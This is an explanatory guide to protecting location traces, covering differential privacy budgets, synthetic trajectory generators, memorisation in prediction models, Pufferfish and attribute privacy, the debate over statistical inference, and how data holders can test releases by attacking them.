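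To cover almost any user, Houssiau and colleagues assumed at most 70 different trips a week. The privacy budget is then 70 × 0.66 = 46.2 for a week and 2,402.4 for a year, which guarantees practically no privacy. Limiting ε to 0.66 per person per week with that cap would have required noise with a scale of 106, and 95% of counts would then have been within 318 people of the true value, instead of about 5.

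Houssiau and colleagues themselves call this attacker very strong and probably unrealistic when the data goes to trusted researchers. Someone who already has everyone else's records and knows the victim's trips has little left to learn. The attack reveals only that the victim is one of 300 million Google Maps users, which is barely sensitive information. *Reply to*, a published response by Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022), describes the data as highly aggregated. Aggregation may well make a practical attack difficult, but the guarantee still covers only a single trip rather than all of a person's trips.

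The guarantee still gives a single trip some protection. If the teacher travelled from the school to the clinic only once, an attacker who was 50% sure beforehand that she had made the trip could become at most 66% sure. But she goes every week, which uses a privacy budget of 52 × 0.66 = 34.3 over a year, so the trips she repeats most have the least protection.

This kind of gap is common. According to the review *Anonymization*, most real uses of differential privacy cannot rule out every attack even in theory, though a growing body of research suggests they may still protect people well in practice. A publisher in that position should state the unit of privacy next to ε and not present ε as a guarantee for all of a person's data.

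### Counting each commuter once

For its commuting study, the teacher's city can avoid most of these problems by putting each person in one cell of the table, defined by home district, work district and usual hour of departure. Each person then changes only one count, by 1. With ε = 1 for everything a person contributes, 95% of the noisy counts are within 3 people of the true count. The city can hide counts that are small after noise is added without increasing ε, but each new yearly edition would add another 1 to the total.

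The table contains no traces, so nobody can link one to a named person. It also has no column for a clinic or a mosque, so a colleague who knows where the teacher lives and works cannot use it to find out where she goes after work. It therefore meets both of the city's requirements, but it describes only the journey to work. A planner who wants to know how people combine work, shopping and school runs in one day needs whole traces, or something that resembles them.

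## Release synthetic traces or a model trained on real ones

Synthetic traces can give a planner whole journeys without releasing any real person's journey. The protection depends on how much of any one person's trace ends up in the model that generates the synthetic ones. The same is true if a company releases a model trained on real traces, such as one that predicts where people will go next.

### How PrivTrace generates journeys

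*PrivTrace* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a differentially private generator. It is a Markov model, which picks each next place using probabilities that depend only on the last place or two. Suppose the city gives it one day of each person's movements and sets ε = 1. On Tuesday, the schoolteacher goes from home to the school, the clinic, the mosque and home again.

1. The program lays a coarse grid over the city, counts the journeys through each square and adds Laplace noise. It divides the busy squares into smaller cells. This uses 0.2 of the budget.
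2. It counts the moves from each cell to every other, after adding an artificial start and end to each journey. The teacher's day then has six moves. The program divides by the length of the journey, so each of her moves adds at most a sixth to a count and her whole day adds at most 1. It then adds noise with a scale of 2.5 to every possible move, including those nobody made. This uses 0.4.
3. It does the same for every sequence of three cells, using the last 0.4.
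4. To generate a journey, it draws a starting cell and then keeps drawing the next cell from the noisy counts until it draws the artificial end. It places a random point in each cell along the way.

The last step uses only noisy numbers, so the city can generate as many journeys as it likes without increasing ε.

Longer sequences would describe journeys better but need far more counts. With 300 cells there are 90,000 possible moves, 27 million sequences of three cells and 8.1 billion sequences of four. Each count gets its own noise, and the longer the sequences, the fewer real journeys there are per count. PrivTrace therefore uses sequences of at most three cells. It uses the three-cell counts only in busy cells, and only if no single next cell is at least five times as common as the second most common. With 300 cells and ε = 1, a cell is busy if its counts total at least about 1,060. If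 each move adds one sixth to that total, about 6,400 people have to pass through the cell.

### What the artificial journeys lose

Once a generated journey reaches the clinic, its next step can depend on the earlier stop at the school but not on the home where it started. PrivTrace draws a likely destination along with each starting cell but doesn't use it to steer the journey, so nothing makes a synthetic teacher go home at night. The model also records the order of places but not the time of day. These are serious losses for a planner who needs whole days.

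Rare trips disappear too. If three people go from the school's cell to the clinic's, they add at most 0.5 to the count for that trip, and the noise is larger than 0.5 about 82% of the time. This loss is partly intended, since rare trips are the most identifying. But a bus planner could miss a small group of patients who need a route.

Wang and colleagues tested PrivTrace on simulated journeys in California, taxi trips in Porto and GPS traces from Beijing. In most settings, its errors were at least 50% smaller than those of two earlier private generators, AdaTrace and DPT. All three methods did worse on long journeys than on short ones. The tests measured only how closely the synthetic data resembled the original data, and did not include an attack.

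The guarantee covers one journey. The Porto test used 200,000 trips from 442 taxis, or about 450 per taxi, so ε = 1 per trip adds up to about ε = 450 for a typical taxi. The city can avoid this by keeping only one randomly chosen day for each person. Each person then contributes one journey, so ε = 1 covers everything they contribute.

### Neural generators and the claim that artificial means private

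Neural networks can produce more realistic traces. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell real traces from artificial ones. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a trace step by step. *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* (Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues, 2026) found that most papers on such generators don't test privacy. People who design these generators tend to assume that output made from random noise can't be linked to anyone.

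Some generators, such as the influential GAN LSTM-TrajGAN, take a real trace as input and mix noise into it. Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2024) trained LSTM-TrajGAN on New York check-ins for *SoK*, a systematic review of trace generators, and the privacy of its output depended on stopping the training early. After the recommended training time, the output points were on average more than 800 metres from the input points, and about 8% of the hours differed. After ten times as much training, which took about 25 minutes, the average distance was 183 metres and every hour was the same.

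A program trained to undo LSTM-TrajGAN's changes moved the output 33% to 50% closer to the original traces in Beijing, and over 20% closer in New York. LSTM-TrajGAN had looked safe because it reduced the accuracy of a program that matches traces to known users from 93.8% to 45.9%. Cherigui and colleagues call generators that rework real traces "blurring models" and conclude that the user-matching test alone gives a false sense of privacy.

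In *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran membership inference on four generators. No generator in their survey had previously been tested this way. The attacker has the complete trained model and tries to identify which traces were in its training data. For the two GANs, the attack measures how confidently the discriminator classifies a trace as real. For the two diffusion models, it measures how well the model removes noise from a trace, since a model often does this better for traces it was trained on.

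| Generator | Type | Training data | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveSim | GAN | GPS traces, mostly Beijing | 0.700 |
| LSTM-TrajGAN | GAN | New York check-ins | 0.503 |
| DiffTraj | Diffusion | Chengdu taxis | 0.501 |
| Diff-RNTraj | Diffusion | Chengdu taxis | 0.495 |

MoveSim clearly leaks to an attacker who has the model, though one with only the artificial traces would have a harder time. The three scores near 0.5 are weak evidence of safety, because Bouras and colleagues tried only one simple attack per model. The score for LSTM-TrajGAN is especially uninformative. The 2024 review had found that its generator works about as well without the discriminator, so an attack on the discriminator may miss whatever the generator has stored. The attack also tests for leaks of the training data, while the main concern in the review was the traces used as input.

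### Flawed claims of differential privacy

Several generators claim differential privacy, but Buchholz and colleagues found that many of these claims fail. They build on earlier work by Miranda-Pascual and colleagues to describe three recurring mistakes.

One flaw is adding noise only to routes that occur in the data and leaving the counts for all other routes at zero. The generator LGAN-DP appears to have this flaw, though its code is not public.

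Another concerns the exponential mechanism, a standard method that picks an output at random, favouring more useful ones. The list of possible outputs has to be fixed in advance. Several methods build the list from the real traces, so an output may be possible only if a particular person is in the data. A generator called RNN-DP relies on one of these methods.

The third mistake is to add noise and then use the original data again. DP-TrajGAN adds noise to the traces that go into its generator but trains its discriminator on the originals, so the discriminator's feedback carries information about the originals to the generator.

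None of the twelve generators in the review gave an adequate guarantee for whole traces. One had a correct proof but applied geo-indistinguishability to each point separately, which leaves the trace as a whole poorly protected.

No one seems to have repaired the flawed methods. Bouras and colleagues repeat the criticism in 2026 and mention no corrected versions. But researchers have now built neural generators with a sound guarantee by adding the noise during training.

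### Private training and what it costs

A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters. For each training example, the program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change the parameters to fit that example better. An unusual trace can have a very large gradient and pull the model strongly towards itself. Private training, known as DP-SGD, limits that pull and then hides it. For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, the update uses

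(1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ].

Here ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of a gradient and C is the maximum length allowed. If C is 0.1, the program shrinks a gradient of length 2 to a twentieth of its size and leaves one of length 0.05 unchanged. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where a larger σ gives more privacy. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the updates.

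The guarantee covers each unit of data whose gradient is clipped separately. In most software, that unit is one training example, such as a single trip. To protect a person, the program has to combine all of that person's traces into one gradient before clipping it. The same method works for language models.

*What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) measures how much differential privacy reduces the usefulness of synthetic traces from a GAN, a variational autoencoder (which learns to compress traces and rebuild them) and a diffusion model based on DiffTraj. The researchers used ε = 10 per trip, with a small allowance δ, on 1.56 million taxi trips in Porto and about 70,000 trips from GeoLife, a set of GPS traces from 182 people.

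On Porto, private training roughly doubled the error in where points fell for the standard diffusion model and the standard autoencoder. The artificial trips kept the city's overall shape but lost the road network. The GAN did about as well as before, or slightly better, partly because it had been poor to begin with. It was the best of the three with private training. The GeoLife results were largely unusable, probably because that dataset is less than a twentieth the size of the Porto one. Even at ε = 50, the diffusion model's error on GeoLife was 2.5 times as large as without private training. Private training also took roughly five to ten times as long, with the standard diffusion model needing 53 hours instead of 6.

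That is a lot to give up for a weak guarantee. About 300 trips from each GeoLife user go into training, so ε = 10 per trip adds up to about 3,000 per person.

Private training leaves a second leak. Each time the standard DiffTraj model generates an artificial trip, it receives eight facts about a real one, including its departure time, length, start and end. Noise added during training does not protect those facts. Leaving them out closes the leak but can make the output much less accurate. In tests without private training, including them cut the diffusion model's error on Porto by 84%. Buchholz and colleagues developed a way to add noise to these inputs as well. With private training, the noisy inputs made the GAN more accurate than it was with no inputs, but made the diffusion model less accurate on Porto.

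Most of the privately trained networks beat PrivTrace on Porto, and the GAN also beat it on GeoLife. The comparison is inconclusive because PrivTrace's published code uses different map settings from its paper. The paper's settings produced so many cells that the program never finished, and PrivTrace's authors did not reply to questions. Buchholz and colleagues judged neither PrivTrace nor the fully protected networks accurate enough for most uses.

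### What prediction models memorise

Companies and cities also train models to predict a person's next location, often without privacy-preserving methods. Someone who can query such a model might input the location of a commuter's workplace and get back the places that person visits after work.

The usual test for memorisation comes from language models. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put a random secret, such as an invented ID number, into the training text. They then ranked it by the model's confidence against all the other values it could have had. If there are R possible values,

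exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank.

A secret ranked first out of 1,024 has an exposure of 10, and one ranked last has an exposure of 0.

*Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) argues that this test can seriously understate the risk for location data. The test assumes that secrets are rare oddities that the model doesn't need to learn. But in location data, the sensitive part is a person's ordinary routine, which a prediction model has to learn. Random sequences of places are also a poor comparison, since the model would rate them as unlikely whether or not it had memorised anything. And one score for the whole model cannot show which people are exposed.

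Their audit compares each person's trace with realistic alternatives. To test for memorised places, it first reduces the trace to its movements, such as 3 km west and then 2 km north, leaving out the starting point. It then finds traces outside the model's training data with similar movements. A model that had learned only general patterns should assign the real trace about the same probability as these others. If it ranks the teacher's trace 5th most likely out of 100, her "preference" score is 0.05, and scores near 0 suggest memorisation. A second score measures how much more likely her trace is under the model than the average alternative.

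The researchers trained models on 2,000 three-day traces at a time from each of three datasets. The table shows the results for a simple neural network.

| Data | Traces rated likelier than the average alternative | Traces ranked in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen phone records | 99.4% | 67% |
| Shanghai phone records | 87.1% | 21.8% |
| GPS traces from a Japanese city | 99.95% | 88.9% |

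Without memorisation, the figures should be roughly 50% and 10%, but some of the excess may come from the study's design. The training set is small, at 2,000 traces, and the Japanese data has more than 30,000 locations, so many of the alternatives probably include places that were absent from the training data. The model would assign those traces a low probability even if it had not memorised anyone's routine. The researchers also filled gaps in the records with each person's inferred home or workplace, which makes the traces more regular than people's actual movements. A model trained on millions of people might memorise a smaller share of them.

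In Shenzhen, people with regular, repetitive movements were memorised most. The teacher's repeated trips to the clinic would put her at greater risk than someone who goes somewhere new every day.

Memorisation did not simply increase with a model's size or accuracy. In Shenzhen, the most accurate of the seven models predicted the next place correctly 92.7% of the time and had an average preference of 0.28, where 0.5 would mean no memorisation. The least accurate, at 32%, memorised the most, averaging 0.05. A Markov model that looks back two places, much like PrivTrace's but without the noise, averaged 0.25, so PrivTrace's protection comes from the noise rather than the simplicity of its model.

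Kouam and colleagues also ran the usual test, Carlini's, on these models. For one model, the planted secret's exposure score was near the bottom of the range for real traces, so the test would have understated the risk. For two others, the score was well above those of real traces, so the test would have overstated it.

Memorised traces also tended to be easier to extract. In one simulation, the attacker knew the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trace and used the model to search for the rest. In another, the attacker knew a person's home and searched for their workplace. In the Shanghai data, both searches generally needed fewer guesses for people with higher memorisation scores, but the link was weaker in some of the other data.

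### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer should start with what one budget covers, and multiply ε by the largest number of those units that one person contributes.

The reviewer should next check whether any step used the raw data without noise. Common places to look are the map's edges, the cell size, the list of possible locations and the choice of settings. Buchholz and colleagues took the edges of their Beijing map from a ring road, which reveals nothing about the people in the data. PrivTrace sets its first grid from the exact number of journeys and how concentrated they are. One journey will rarely change that grid, but a strict proof has to account for the possibility. The reviewer should also read the code as well as the paper. Wang and colleagues found steps in AdaTrace's code that broke its promised guarantee, and had to fix them before comparing the methods.

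Finally, someone should have tested the generator by attacking it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, recommends planting artificial records in the training data and then trying to detect their influence. The attacker should have the same access the public will have, either to the model or only to its output. If the publisher releases only the traces, *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) offers a test that does not need the model. It compares the released records with the training data and with similar real records kept out of training. If those two sets of real records are the same size and ε = 1 per record, on average no more than 73% of the records that the test flags as matches should come from the training data. A significantly higher share would show that the claimed guarantee is false.

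## Work out what a formal guarantee promises about sensitive attributes

The privacy budget ε limits how much one person's data can affect a release, but the schoolteacher cares more about how sure a colleague could become that she has kidney disease. Sometimes ε sets a precise limit on that certainty, but in other cases the colleague could become almost certain even when ε is tiny.

### From ε to an attacker's odds

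The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Suppose an attacker wonders whether the teacher's data is in a dataset and already knows everything else in it. By Bayes' rule, seeing an output o changes the attacker's odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × Pr[o | her data is in] / Pr[o | her data is not in].

The fraction on the right compares two datasets that differ by one person's data. Differential privacy keeps that fraction between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the odds can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with probability p can therefore reach at most

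e^ε·p / (1 − p + e^ε·p).

The table applies this to three guarantees. In the last row, the attacker is choosing between two places where the teacher might be.

| Guarantee | Largest factor | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 23% |
| ε = 2.64, for one person's day in Google's mobility reports | 14 | 12% | 61% |
| Noise with a factor of 2 per 200 m, for places 2 km apart | 1,024 | 91% | 99% |

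The guarantee also limits how far an attacker's confidence can fall. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 10% confident cannot drop below 3.9%, so the release can do little to clear someone of a false suspicion.

The first two rows concern whether her data is in the dataset at all. An attacker may already know that it is, and wonder whether her day included the clinic or the park. Replacing her clinic day with her park day takes two steps, a removal and an addition, and each can change the odds by a factor of up to e^ε. For an attacker who starts at 10%, the limit then rises from 23% to 45% at ε = 1, and from 61% to 96% at ε = 2.64. Some definitions count the replacement as one step, and then the original limits apply. Kifer and Machanavajjhala analyse the two kinds of definition separately in *Pufferfish*, and anyone reading a guarantee about a sensitive attribute should check which kind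 it uses.

### How often an attacker reaches the limit

All these figures are worst cases, but some are much rarer than others. In Google's reports, one person can appear in up to 12 visitor counts a day. Even if an attacker knows everyone else's contributions, a noisy count supports the truth by its full factor only when the noise is positive, which happens half the time. This would happen for all 12 counts on about one day in 4,096, or once in 11 years. Reaching the full factor of 14 would also require the home and work figures to support the truth by their full factors.

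With noise on a single position, the worst case is close to the normal one. A report that lands 484 metres to one side, the median error, is still about 230 times as likely to be produced from the true place as from a place 2 km away. That is enough to raise an observer's confidence in the true place from 10% to 96%. So the 61% in the table is a remote possibility, while the 99% is close to what an observer should expect.

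### Patterns learned from other people

The calculation compares a world with the teacher's data to a world without it, so it doesn't limit what an attacker could learn in both. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They rise whether or not she took part. The finding may also help her by persuading her to quit. Differential privacy aims to prevent only the harm that comes from taking part.

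In a hypothetical example, a research group collects location traces from 10,000 volunteers, who also state their religion. Of these volunteers, 500 spend part of every Friday in a certain district, and 450 of those are Muslim. The group publishes both counts with noise added, using ε = 0.5 for each, for a total of ε = 1 per volunteer. The noise is small enough that the share of Muslims calculated from the published counts is still close to 90%.

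The teacher's employer knows she goes to that district every Friday and, before reading the study, thought there was a 5% chance that she was Muslim. After reading it, the employer puts the chance at about 90%. The odds have risen by a factor of 171, although ε = 1 allows a factor of only 2.72.

The study has still kept its guarantee. If the teacher was one of the 450, leaving her out would have changed the true share from 90% to 89.98%. If she was not a volunteer, the employer would have drawn the same conclusion about her. That conclusion could be wrong, since she might have a Friday job there or the volunteers might be unusual, but the privacy budget doesn't affect whether it is.

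A model trained privately, with DP-SGD, has the same limitation, because a useful model still has to learn what regular Friday visits signify.

The employer needed to know both the pattern and where the teacher spends her Fridays. Noise in the study's counts hides neither, but noise on her own reported position does limit the inference. Suppose an observer is sure that she is either at home or in the mosque 430 metres away, and sees one report made with the noise setting from the table. Her religion affects the report only by affecting where she is. The report can therefore change the odds on her religion by a factor of at most 4.4, whatever the observer knows about who goes to mosques. An observer who began with a 10% estimate that she is Muslim could raise it to at most 33%. The protection weakens quickly with repeated reports, and five such evenings raise that limit from 4.4 to about 1,700.

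### Why a useful release can always reveal something new

A stronger guarantee would cover the employer's inference too. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can provide this guarantee against every attacker.

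In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is secret. An attacker has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which reveals little by itself. If a database then publishes average heights by nationality, the attacker can work out her height. This works even if she isn't in the database, and adding a little noise to the average barely protects her.

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) sets out the general proof in more detail. The proof uses the release as the key to a coded message. Suppose a city is about to publish whether more people cycled or took the bus last Tuesday, and nobody can guess which. Someone who knows that more people cycled, and that the teacher is a dialysis patient, tells the attacker, "She is a patient if more people cycled, and not if more took the bus." If more people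 had taken the bus, the two conditions would be swapped. The attacker learns nothing about her illness from the message until the city publishes its figures, which then reveal that she is a patient. The proof uses error-correcting codes to handle noisy releases, so the attack still works if the release is accurate enough to be useful.

Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. With published data, the analyst and the attacker read the same numbers.

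Dwork and Naor call this attacker "arguably contrived" because the attacker needs help from someone who already knows the secret. Their result means that a publisher has to give up part of Dalenius's goal, but they don't conclude that protecting data is pointless. Differential privacy gives up the absolute promise and limits only the risk that taking part adds. Other definitions keep a promise about what an attacker can learn, but they assume limits on what the attacker already knows or protect only certain facts.

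### When one person's data reveals another's

The odds calculation assumed that the attacker knew the rest of the dataset. The limit also holds for an attacker who doesn't know the rest but believes it is unrelated to the teacher's data. But other people's data can be related to hers. If her husband drives her to the clinic and waits, his phone records the same stop, and his trace is still good evidence of where she was after hers is deleted.

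Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that differential privacy guarantees the e^ε limit on odds only against attackers who treat each person's presence in the data and record as independent of everyone else's. If an attacker knows of any correlation, some differentially private procedures will exceed the limit. They give GPS traces as an example of correlated data.

Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, worked out by how much. They say that a procedure has ν-inferential privacy for a person if, for any two possible values a and b of that person's data x and any set S of outputs that can occur,

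Pr[x = a | output in S] / Pr[x = b | output in S] ≤ e^ν · Pr[x = a] / Pr[x = b].

This limits the change in odds directly, whereas ε limits the effect of one person's data. Ghosh and Kleinberg count replacing a person's data as one step. Their ν depends on what the attacker believes about how people's data are connected.

| How people's data are connected | Limit on ν | Highest belief from 10%, at ε = 1 |
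|---|---|---|
| Not at all | ε | 23% |
| Two people with identical data | 2ε | 45% |
| Five people with identical data | 5ε | 94% |
| Many weak links, total influence at most 0.5 | 4ε | 86% |

For the last row, Ghosh and Kleinberg measure the influence γ of one person on another. If everyone else's data is fixed, changing the first person's data can multiply or divide the probability of any fact about the second by at most e^(2γ). If the influences on each person add up to at most 1 − δ, then ν is at most 2ε/δ. Suppose two colleagues each have an influence of 0.25 on the teacher, and nobody in the dataset is influenced more than she is. The total is 0.5, so δ is 0.5 and ν is at most 4ε. To guarantee ν = 1, the city would have to set ε = 0.25.

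This formula overstates the limit when the links are very weak, approaching 2ε while the true limit approaches ε. As the total influence approaches 1, the ratio of ν to ε can grow without limit, and a small increase in correlation can sharply weaken the protection. Well-designed methods can have this problem too. For yes-or-no data with a strong form of positive correlation, adding Laplace noise to a total protects no better than the worst method with the same ε.

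A city can account for the connections within couples and families by making the household the unit of privacy. Looser connections, such as those within a congregation or workplace, are harder to account for because nobody has a list of them or knows how strong they are.

### Pufferfish

Kifer and Machanavajjhala designed Pufferfish, a general framework for privacy definitions, so that publishers could state such assumptions openly. The publisher lists the possible secrets and chooses pairs of them that an attacker should not be able to tell apart. The publisher also chooses a set of beliefs that attackers might hold about how the data arose. A procedure M is ε-Pufferfish private if, for every chosen pair of secrets s and s′, every belief θ under which both are possible, and every output o,

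Pr[M(Data) = o | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = o | s′, θ],

and the same holds with s and s′ swapped. These probabilities include the attacker's uncertainty about the data as well as the randomness of the procedure. An attacker with one of the chosen beliefs can therefore change the odds between s and s′ by at most e^ε, even if people's data are correlated.

The choice of pairs makes the definition flexible. In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example, it can hide which disease Bob has without hiding that he is ill. For data recorded over time, *Composition Properties of Inferential Privacy for Time-Series Data* (2017) pairs every two values that a person's data could have at the same moment. For the teacher's trace, this limits what an attacker can learn about where she was at 16:10. But it doesn't pair "she is a dialysis patient" with "she is not", and small clues from many afternoons could together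 reveal a diagnosis. To protect the illness itself, the city would have to list it as a secret and describe how patients' movements differ from other people's.

Choosing which beliefs to allow for is harder. A cautious publisher might want to allow for every possible belief, but Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that this would make any two datasets nearly indistinguishable. They call this no-free-lunch privacy, and it leaves the data useless. If a city has 500,000 phones in its data, a count of 0 would have to look much like a count of 500,000. With Laplace noise and ε = 1, that requires a noise scale of 500,000. At the other extreme, a publisher who allows for only one belief gets no guarantee against an attacker who believes something else. Differential privacy corresponds to the set of all beliefs in which people's records are independent. A publisher who wants more than that has to model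 how residents move together, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the model is.

Pufferfish guarantees also don't always hold over several releases. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a second release can reveal the entire dataset. Suppose the only secret is whether the teacher is a patient. A program publishes two complete datasets, first one in which she is a patient and then one in which she is not. One is real, and the program has drawn the other at random from what the attacker already believes about the data. The attacker can't tell which is real, so by Pufferfish's definition the release leaks nothing about the secret. If the program runs again, the real dataset stays the same but the invented one probably changes, so the attacker can tell which is real.

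The Pufferfish definition allows Bai and colleagues' examples, although they call them pathological and nobody would publish data this way. This gap in the definition matters for a city that publishes every year. Bai and colleagues proved that the budgets add up only under extra conditions much like those of differential privacy. They recommend taking an existing differentially private method and adjusting its ε for the correlations in the data. In their tests on Markov chains, this gave much more accurate answers than earlier work.

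For most publishers, Ghosh and Kleinberg's work also supports keeping differential privacy and choosing a smaller ε if people's data are closely connected.

### Attribute privacy

Attribute privacy mostly concerns facts about groups, despite its name. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) distinguishes three things a data holder might want to protect.

| Kind | What it protects | Example |
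|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person's value of an attribute | The teacher's religion |
| Dataset | A property of everyone in the dataset | The share of a hospital's patients with a certain disease |
| Distribution | A property of the population behind the dataset | The make-up of the market that a company is targeting |

Differential privacy already provides the individual kind of protection for everyone, though Zhang and colleagues note that it does not stop inferences from population statistics. They define the other two kinds as versions of the Pufferfish privacy framework. For a dataset, the secrets are possible ranges for a summary of the sensitive attribute, such as "under half of these people are Muslim" and "at least half are". The release must make any two such ranges hard to tell apart.

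In principle, this could hide the Friday pattern from the employer, but it would take far more noise. Differential privacy hides one person, so at ε = 1 a single count needs noise with a scale of 1. Hiding whether 50 or 450 of the 500 Friday visitors are Muslim means hiding a difference of 400 people, which requires a scale of 400. About 5% of the noisy counts for this group of 500 would then be wrong by more than 1,200.

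Deleting the religion column is not enough, because other columns are correlated with religion and can still reveal it. The general method for adding the right amount of noise can require exponentially many calculations. Zhang and colleagues offer two faster methods, but one works only for certain statistics, such as averages of data that roughly follow bell curves, and the other needs a model of how the attributes depend on each other.

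*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) applies attribute privacy to advertising, where the secret could be the share of an audience with a sensitive attribute. It concludes that any minimally useful advertising system will reveal something new about its audiences. Attribute privacy can still give the operator some control over what the system reveals.

The idea works better for a company with a trade secret than for the teacher, because her employer could find the mosque on a map even if the research group hid its Friday figures.

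### The dispute over inference

Researchers disagree about whether the employer's inference violates the teacher's privacy. The argument became public in 2021, when the US Census Bureau was preparing to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues used census data to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions appeared as accurate with the differentially private data as with the 2010 census data. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

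Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the result showed the system working as intended. The predictions rely on a general relationship between names, neighbourhoods and ethnicity, so a voter who moves across the country may get a different prediction. Calling this a violation would, they wrote, "define science to be a privacy attack". *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* takes a similar view of an even simpler method, guessing that everyone belongs to the majority race in their census block. The guess is right about 75% of the time, and the paper calls this a "simple inference non-attack" because census data is supposed to make such guesses possible.

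In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, the legal scholar Solove (2026) considers inference from the perspective of the person it is about. His main example is the US retailer Target, which inferred that customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins, according to a 2012 report in the *New York Times*. The customers thought they were revealing only what they had bought, but they also revealed information about their health, and it was no comfort to them that Target had learned the pattern from other shoppers.

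These positions are closer than they look. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, accept that an insurer knows more about a smoker after the study and that his premiums may rise, but they deny that the study leaked his information, because the same thing would have happened without him. That is a reasonable way to decide what a publisher is responsible for. Refusing to answer the census would not have made a voter any safer from the North Carolina predictions. But the voter may still have grounds for complaint, and whoever uses the prediction may still have done something wrong.

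The appeal to science is also more convincing for some findings than for others. Mary can stop smoking, but the Friday visitors gain nothing when employers learn from a study what their visits signify. Even if ε is small, the research group still has to decide whether it should publish that figure.

### Why privacy law struggles with inference

Solove argues that inference undermines two foundations of privacy law, one of which is consent. Most privacy laws require companies to tell people what data they collect and let them agree or opt out. If a company can infer an illness from shopping data, the customer has agreed to share a list of purchases without knowing that it reveals the illness.

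The other is the special protection for sensitive data such as health and religion. Solove cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred personal attributes, including health, religion, politics and income, from other data. He sees no easy solution, because treating all data that could reveal such things as sensitive would cover almost everything, while protecting only data that states them outright would let companies infer the rest from ordinary data.

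Virginia's protection for data that reveals religious beliefs has this difficulty. A record of a stop inside a mosque probably qualifies. It is less clear whether a record of weekly visits to a 2 km cell containing a mosque would qualify, or whether it would only do so once someone had trained a model to infer religious beliefs from such visits.

Solove may be too pessimistic about separating sensitive data from other data. In the Shenzhen study, a week of movement predicted gender barely better than chance, while anyone can interpret a visit to a dialysis clinic without AI. A regulator could classify data by how accurately current methods infer each attribute from each kind of data. It would have to keep testing, because data that was harmless when a company collected it could become sensitive as models improve.

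## Test protected location data by attacking it

Coarsened or blurred traces often have no formal guarantee, and those that do may be protected for only one trip or by a guarantee so loose that it permits a factor in the millions. To find out what someone could learn from a release in practice, the data holder has to attack it. A successful attack shows that the protection is too weak, though a failed one proves little, as with published counts. Repeating the attack at several settings shows how much privacy each increase in noise or coarsening adds.

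### The order of a test

Suppose the schoolteacher's city wants to release commuting traces with every position moved at random, and has to decide how far to move them.

1. The city chooses the secret and turns it into a question with a checkable answer, such as "Which of these traces is the teacher's?" or "What kind of place was she at on Tuesday at 16:10?" It can mark the answers because it holds the original data.
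2. It gives the attacker realistic outside data: a public map, home and work addresses, perhaps a few sightings. The attacker should also know how the protection works, since researchers who use the data will need to know that too. If the attack relies on a trained model, the city keeps the people under attack out of the training data.
3. It works out how often the attacker would be right without the release.
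4. It runs the same attack on the original traces and on several levels of protection. If the attack fails even on the original traces, its failure on the protected ones means nothing.
5. It reports how the results vary from person to person as well as the average. If an attacker is on average 5% sure of the right answer for 1,000 people, all of them might be at 5%, or 50 might be completely exposed and the rest safe.

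### Measuring how wrong the attacker is

The usual score comes from Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying Location Privacy*. An attacker who sees the released data o rarely arrives at a single answer, and instead gives each possible answer x a probability. If the true answer is x*, the attacker's expected error is

Σ Pr[x | o] · d(x, x*),

where d is the distance between an answer and the truth. It can be a distance in metres, or simply 0 for right and 1 for wrong. A larger error means more privacy.

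The table scores three invented attackers who want to know where the teacher was at 16:10, when she was at the dialysis clinic.

| Attacker's belief | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 50% clinic, 40% school, 10% home | 1.5 km |
| 100% school | 2.6 km |
| 100% clinic | 0 |

The second and third attackers are equally certain, but only the third is correct. Shokri and colleagues therefore separate certainty from correctness and argue that only correctness measures privacy. The data holder can calculate correctness because it has the true answer, which the attacker lacks.

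They used the score to check two older measures on traces of 20 vehicles in San Francisco, with the area divided into 40 regions. They made the attacker deliberately strong by letting it learn each vehicle's habits from the same traces it attacked. K-anonymity, measured as the number of vehicles sharing a region, sometimes overstated privacy and sometimes understated it. Entropy, a measure of the attacker's uncertainty, tracked the attacker's error more closely but understated privacy by a factor of up to five. The sample is tiny, but the k-anonymity result is unsurprising because the measure ignores what the attacker already knows.

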